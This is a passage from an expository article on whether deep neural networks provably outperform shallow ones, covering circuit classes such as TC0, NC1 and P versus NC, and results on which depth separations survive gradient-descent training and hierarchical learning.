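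Experts disagree about how soon the largest separations will be proved. Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A day later, after OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". The following week, Fortnow told readers of Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

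Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the P versus NC question, because P could differ from NP and still equal NC. The November bounds do not settle it either, because they concern the number of operations needed to multiply matrices and compute Fourier transforms, and both tasks have circuits of logarithmic depth.

### Polynomial factors and fixed sizes

A polynomial difference in size can determine whether engineers can build a network. If the smallest shallow network for a task has size n^10, then for inputs of length 1,000 it has 10^30 neurons, whereas Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10^11 parameters. Even if TC0 contained all of P, engineers would still need deep networks for such a task.

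Depth gives a smaller saving of this kind for parity, which is in TC0. The depth-2 threshold circuit for a million bits has about a trillion wires, because each of its million first-layer gates reads every bit. A tree of XOR gates has depth 20 and about two million wires, fewer by a factor of 500,000.

Complexity classes also describe how size grows with input length, whereas a trained model has a fixed size and a maximum input length. For any fixed length, some shallow circuit computes any given function, if only by listing every input on which the answer is 1. A proof that TC0 does not contain all of P would not show whether a 10-layer network with a trillion parameters could match a particular 100-layer one, because the shallow networks might become too large only for inputs far longer than anyone uses.

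A gap at one size, like the one Urban and colleagues measured, also does not show how the gap grows. To support the claim that no polynomially larger shallow network would match a deep one, an experiment must vary the input length and measure how quickly the required width grows, as Merrill and Sabharwal began to do with permutations.

### Layer counts and the logarithm of the input length

The open questions about circuits concern different depths, and current models are deep enough to be relevant to only some of them. The table compares several ways depth could grow, with logarithms rounded.

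| Input length n | log₂ n | (log₂ n)² | √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 32 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 1 million | 20 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 900 | 31,623 |

The recent language models listed in the previous section have between 61 and 126 layers. On an input of a million tokens, 100 layers is five times log n and a quarter of (log n)², well within the range that NC allows. Ten layers is half of log n.

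Comparing 100 layers with 10 resembles asking whether logarithmic depth is more powerful than constant depth, which is the question of TC0 versus NC1. On an input of 1,000 tokens, however, the two models have depths of about (log n)² and log n, so the comparison is between two levels inside NC. Strictly speaking, a model with a fixed number of layers stays in TC0 however many it has, and the comparison with log n only indicates which growth rate its layer count could match.

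P versus NC has little bearing on either comparison, because resolving it would not settle whether TC0 equals NC1. Even if P = NC, a 100-layer network could have a large advantage over a 10-layer one.

P versus NC becomes relevant when the number of serial steps grows like a power of n, as it can in a model that writes out its reasoning or in a recurrent network with a nonlinear update. The same argument could then be made about written reasoning instead of layers. If models that reason at length do better because of the extra serial steps, and no wider model of polylogarithmic depth and polynomial size could match them as inputs grow, then P is not contained in nonuniform NC.

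The premises are no easier to establish in this version. Written reasoning gives a model more positions at which to compute, as filler does, and training on written steps shows it intermediate results that it would otherwise have to discover. Step counts alone also cannot distinguish the two kinds of growth on short inputs. Up to 65,536 tokens, √n is no larger than (log n)² except on inputs of a few tokens, so a model that needed √n steps would not appear more serial than one that needed (log n)².

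### Functions that deep networks can represent but not learn

Some of the functions that separate deep networks from shallow ones do not help explain why depth works in practice, because training does not find them even when the network is deep enough. In 2019 Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied fractals such as the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After 10 levels, 1,024 intervals remain, and the network must tell points in these intervals from points in the gaps.

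A ReLU network of width 10 and depth 21 can do this without error, because each pair of layers folds the two halves of the set on top of each other, much like the tent map. At any fixed depth, the width needed grows exponentially with the number of levels.

Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps the examples come from. Half of the examples always lie in the set. If half of the others come from the largest gap, a quarter from the next level, an eighth from the third, and so on, a network that has learned only the first three levels misclassifies about 6% of all examples. Depth 4 with width 40 is enough to reach that error. If all the others come from the smallest gaps, a network that cannot resolve the finest level can do little better than guess.

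Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient-based training is likely to fail in this second case, however deep the network is. At the start of training, the network's output consists of long straight pieces, each covering many tiny intervals and gaps. Positive and negative examples alternate along each piece, so their effects on the gradient almost cancel, and the weights hardly move. The separation is strongest where training fails, and they conjectured that this holds in general. They advised taking any depth separation that ignores training "with a grain of salt".

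Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved part of the conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. By their definition, shallow networks weakly approximate a target if they beat a constant guess by at least 1 divided by some polynomial. If depth-3 networks of a certain width cannot weakly approximate a target, gradient descent on a network of any depth makes almost no progress toward learning it in polynomially many steps.

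The gradient for each weight is essentially the average over inputs of the target times some function of the input. With a standard choice of starting weights, that function is not steep, so a depth-3 network can approximate it by treating each cell of a fine grid separately. If the target has almost no correlation with any such network, every gradient is close to 0 and the weights stay near their starting values. Telgarsky's zigzag is a target of this kind, so gradient descent cannot learn it, although a small deep network computes it exactly.

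The grid limits what the theorem implies about practice. The depth-3 networks in the theorem's condition may have width up to 2d·α^d, where d is the number of inputs. Here α grows faster than any polynomial in the parameter that makes the target harder, such as the number of folds in the zigzag. For d = 10 and α = 1,000, the width limit is 2 × 10^31 neurons. Few functions would be beyond networks of that size, so the theorem rules out much less for images than for functions of one variable.

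Parity shows that functions computed by shallow circuits can also be hard to learn. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of 30 input bits. A depth-2 threshold circuit with at most 31 gates can compute any such parity. But there are about a billion possible subsets, and any two of these parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. Malach and colleagues consider statistical-query algorithms, which receive only approximate averages over the examples. Almost every average is the same whichever subset is correct, so such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries.

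These results suggest that if gradient descent learns a task with a deep network, a depth-3 network should do at least somewhat better than chance on it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz cite experimental results that fit this from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where a network gets five guesses per image. A network with one hidden layer included the right category 25% of the time and a three-layer network 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guesses.

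But beating chance by a little is a weak requirement. The best small depth-3 network might reach only 51% accuracy on a function that a deeper network learns to 99% accuracy by gradient descent. Learnable functions can therefore still have a depth separation at high accuracy.

### Separations that survive training

In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) proved a separation in which gradient descent does learn the target. The target is 1 inside a ball of radius between 1 and 2 and 0 outside it. The stronger network has one hidden layer of smooth neurons with fixed random weights, and gradient descent trains only the weights of the final sum, which the network then clips to between 0 and 1. The sum only has to slope downwards across the surface of the ball, because clipping turns a steep enough slope into a sharp edge. For a broad class of input distributions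 that look the same in every direction, gradient descent reaches any required accuracy with polynomially many neurons, examples and steps.

Without the clipping, a depth-2 network needs width exponential in d to get its average squared error below c/d⁴, for some constant c > 0. For d = 100 that error is c divided by 100 million, which is too small to notice in practice, and the inputs again have a very heavy tail. Safran and Lee also proved a version with bounded inputs, in which standard gradient descent on a depth-2 network needs exponentially many steps to get below a constant error. In both versions, all three premises of the argument from practice to theory are proved. However, both concern a single extra nonlinearity, at depths where there is no barrier to proving separations.

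Depth can also reduce the number of examples needed when width is unlimited. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) measured a network by the sum of its squared weights instead of its number of neurons. Their learner looks for small weights that fit the examples well, as training with weight decay does. To learn Daniely's sine function of an inner product, described earlier, it needs a number of examples polynomial in d with depth 3 and exponential in d with depth 2.

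The depth-2 learner fails because it has an easier way to fit the data:

1. For any set of examples, some depth-2 network fits them exactly with fairly small weights.
2. The learner prefers small weights, so the network it chooses has weights no larger than that.
3. At depth 2, only networks with exponentially large weights come close to the target, whatever their width.

The learner therefore returns a network that matches the examples but is wrong on other inputs, until there are so many examples that fitting them also requires huge weights. At depth 3, a network with small weights can compute the target, so a standard bound guarantees that polynomially many examples are enough.

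Parkinson and colleagues also proved that if a depth-2 network can learn a function from polynomially many examples, a depth-3 network can too.

In this result, the practical advantage is that the deeper network needs less data, although a wide enough shallow network could represent the function. The proof still relies on a depth separation, but in the size of the weights. It also assumes that the learner finds the best balance between fit and weight size, which gradient descent may not do. That could be why Wang and colleagues saw 64-layer networks do much worse than 4-layer ones on some fixed sets of recorded data.

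### Learning a hierarchy one level at a time

A common explanation for the success of deep learning is that natural data are hierarchical, with edges forming shapes and shapes forming objects, and that each layer learns one level. Until recently, most theory of this kind covered networks with two or three layers. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) analyses target functions that depend on a few combinations of the inputs, then on fewer combinations of those. Once gradient descent has learned one level, the next layer has a lower-dimensional problem to learn, so a deep network needs far fewer examples than a shallow one for these functions.

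In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved a result for data generated by a simple grammar with any number of levels. A label at the top is replaced by s symbols, each of those by s more, and so on for L levels, which gives a text of s^L tokens. Each symbol has m possible replacements, one of which is chosen at random. The learner sees only the text and its label.

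Earlier researchers had conjectured, from experiments and informal arguments, that a deep network needs about m^L examples to learn the grammar and a shallow one about m^(s^L). With s = 2, m = 4 and L = 4, the text has 16 tokens, and the deep network would need 256 examples and the shallow one about 4.3 billion. Ren and colleagues proved the conjecture for deep networks by showing that a convolutional network with L layers learns the grammar from roughly m^L examples when gradient descent trains the layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the text.

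The bottom layer can learn without the others because two groups of tokens that come from the same symbol are synonyms, and each label occurs as often with one as with the other. The layer learns to give synonyms the same output. The next layer then receives a text with s times fewer symbols and can learn in the same way. This requires that the label be correlated with the lowest-level groups, that a layer not overfit to what the layers above it should learn, and that its outputs differ for different symbols.

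The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples is still a conjecture. Proving it would have no direct consequences for P versus NC, because the claim concerns the amount of data. One can find the label by merging groups of symbols level by level, so for a fixed vocabulary the task is in NC1. A proof that polynomial-size networks of constant depth cannot represent some family of such tasks would separate TC0 from NC1.

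Not every hierarchical function is easy to learn. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) shows that functions built by repeatedly combining separate groups of inputs are sensitive to noise. In a tree where each node outputs the majority of the three nodes below it, flipping each input bit with probability 1% changes the answer about 1.5% of the time with one level, 7% with five levels and 26% with ten.

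Noise sensitivity makes learning hard because simple functions of a few inputs are only weakly correlated with the answer. In the ten-level tree, which has 59,049 inputs, a single bit matches the answer 50.05% of the time, and a learner can detect this difference from chance with about a million examples. If every node computes parity instead, a single bit matches the answer exactly half the time, so the bottom layer has nothing to learn from and layer-by-layer training cannot start.

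Labels for the intermediate levels remove this obstacle. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) assumes that each training example has many labels, some simple and some complex. A photograph of a car might also have labels for wheels, windows and dark areas. Each label must be a simple function of the input or of simpler labels, but the learner does not know which labels depend on which. Daniely proved that gradient descent, training a residual network one layer at a time, learns all the labels from polynomially many examples.

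The early layers learn the simplest labels. Further layers make those predictions cleaner, until the labels that depend on them are easy to learn as well. The theorem requires far more layers than is practical. With a million examples, it requires at least 510 per level, so a ten-level hierarchy takes more than 5,100.

For any Boolean circuit of polynomial size, Daniely constructs a hierarchy that contains the circuit's output as one of its labels. Earlier results covered only functions with circuits of logarithmic depth, and almost all of those needed only depth 2. Daniely describes some of the new functions as requiring polynomial depth. For Boolean functions and networks of polynomial size, this is true only if nonuniform NC does not contain all of P, which is unproved. Otherwise, polylogarithmic depth would be enough for all of these functions.

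The result is compatible with that of Malach and colleagues because a shallow network can predict the simplest labels, and each later step starts from what the network has already learned. The result also shows how a task could satisfy all three premises at large depths. If P is not contained in nonuniform NC, some function has no polynomial-size network of polylogarithmic depth, but gradient descent can still train a deeper network to compute it, given the right intermediate labels.

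Daniely suggests that the internet supplies huge numbers of such labels, because people describe the same things at many levels of detail. He also models a person who can report random majority votes over the gates of their own internal circuit, and proves that enough reports make the circuit learnable. With 100 gates per level and each vote taken over three of them, this requires tens of thousands of reports per level, ignoring logarithmic factors. Whether real text is rich enough to serve as these reports is an empirical question.

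### Whether natural tasks are the hard ones

A proved separation would not by itself explain why deep networks succeed at recognising images or translating text, because the hard function in the proof might be unrelated to those tasks, as it usually has been so far. The known separations for real inputs use zigzags, thin shells and inputs exponentially far from the origin. Safran and colleagues describe such settings as often "contrived", and note that the functions in machine learning tend to be smooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly remarks that Telgarsky's theorem proves an exponential advantage for some explicit functions.

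A proof of P ≠ NC would have wider reach, because it would put every P-complete problem outside NC. One such problem, similar to a task people give language models, is predicting what a given program outputs after t steps, where t is at most polynomial in the input length. The proof would show that no model with polylogarithmic depth and polynomial size can do this for all programs. It would not show that such models fail on the programs people usually write, since P-completeness concerns the hardest inputs and many real programs do work that can run in parallel.

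A proof that P ≠ NC would also not show which other natural problems lie outside NC. If someone had proved it before the 2026 matching algorithm appeared, bipartite matching would have seemed a plausible candidate, and the proof would have left its status open.

Connecting a separation to a practical task requires showing that the hard problem can be translated into that task. This is possible for some puzzles, such as the swapping task of Gan and colleagues, which is composing permutations described in words. Nobody has found such a translation for recognising a dog in a photograph, and that task has no agreed mathematical definition to start from.
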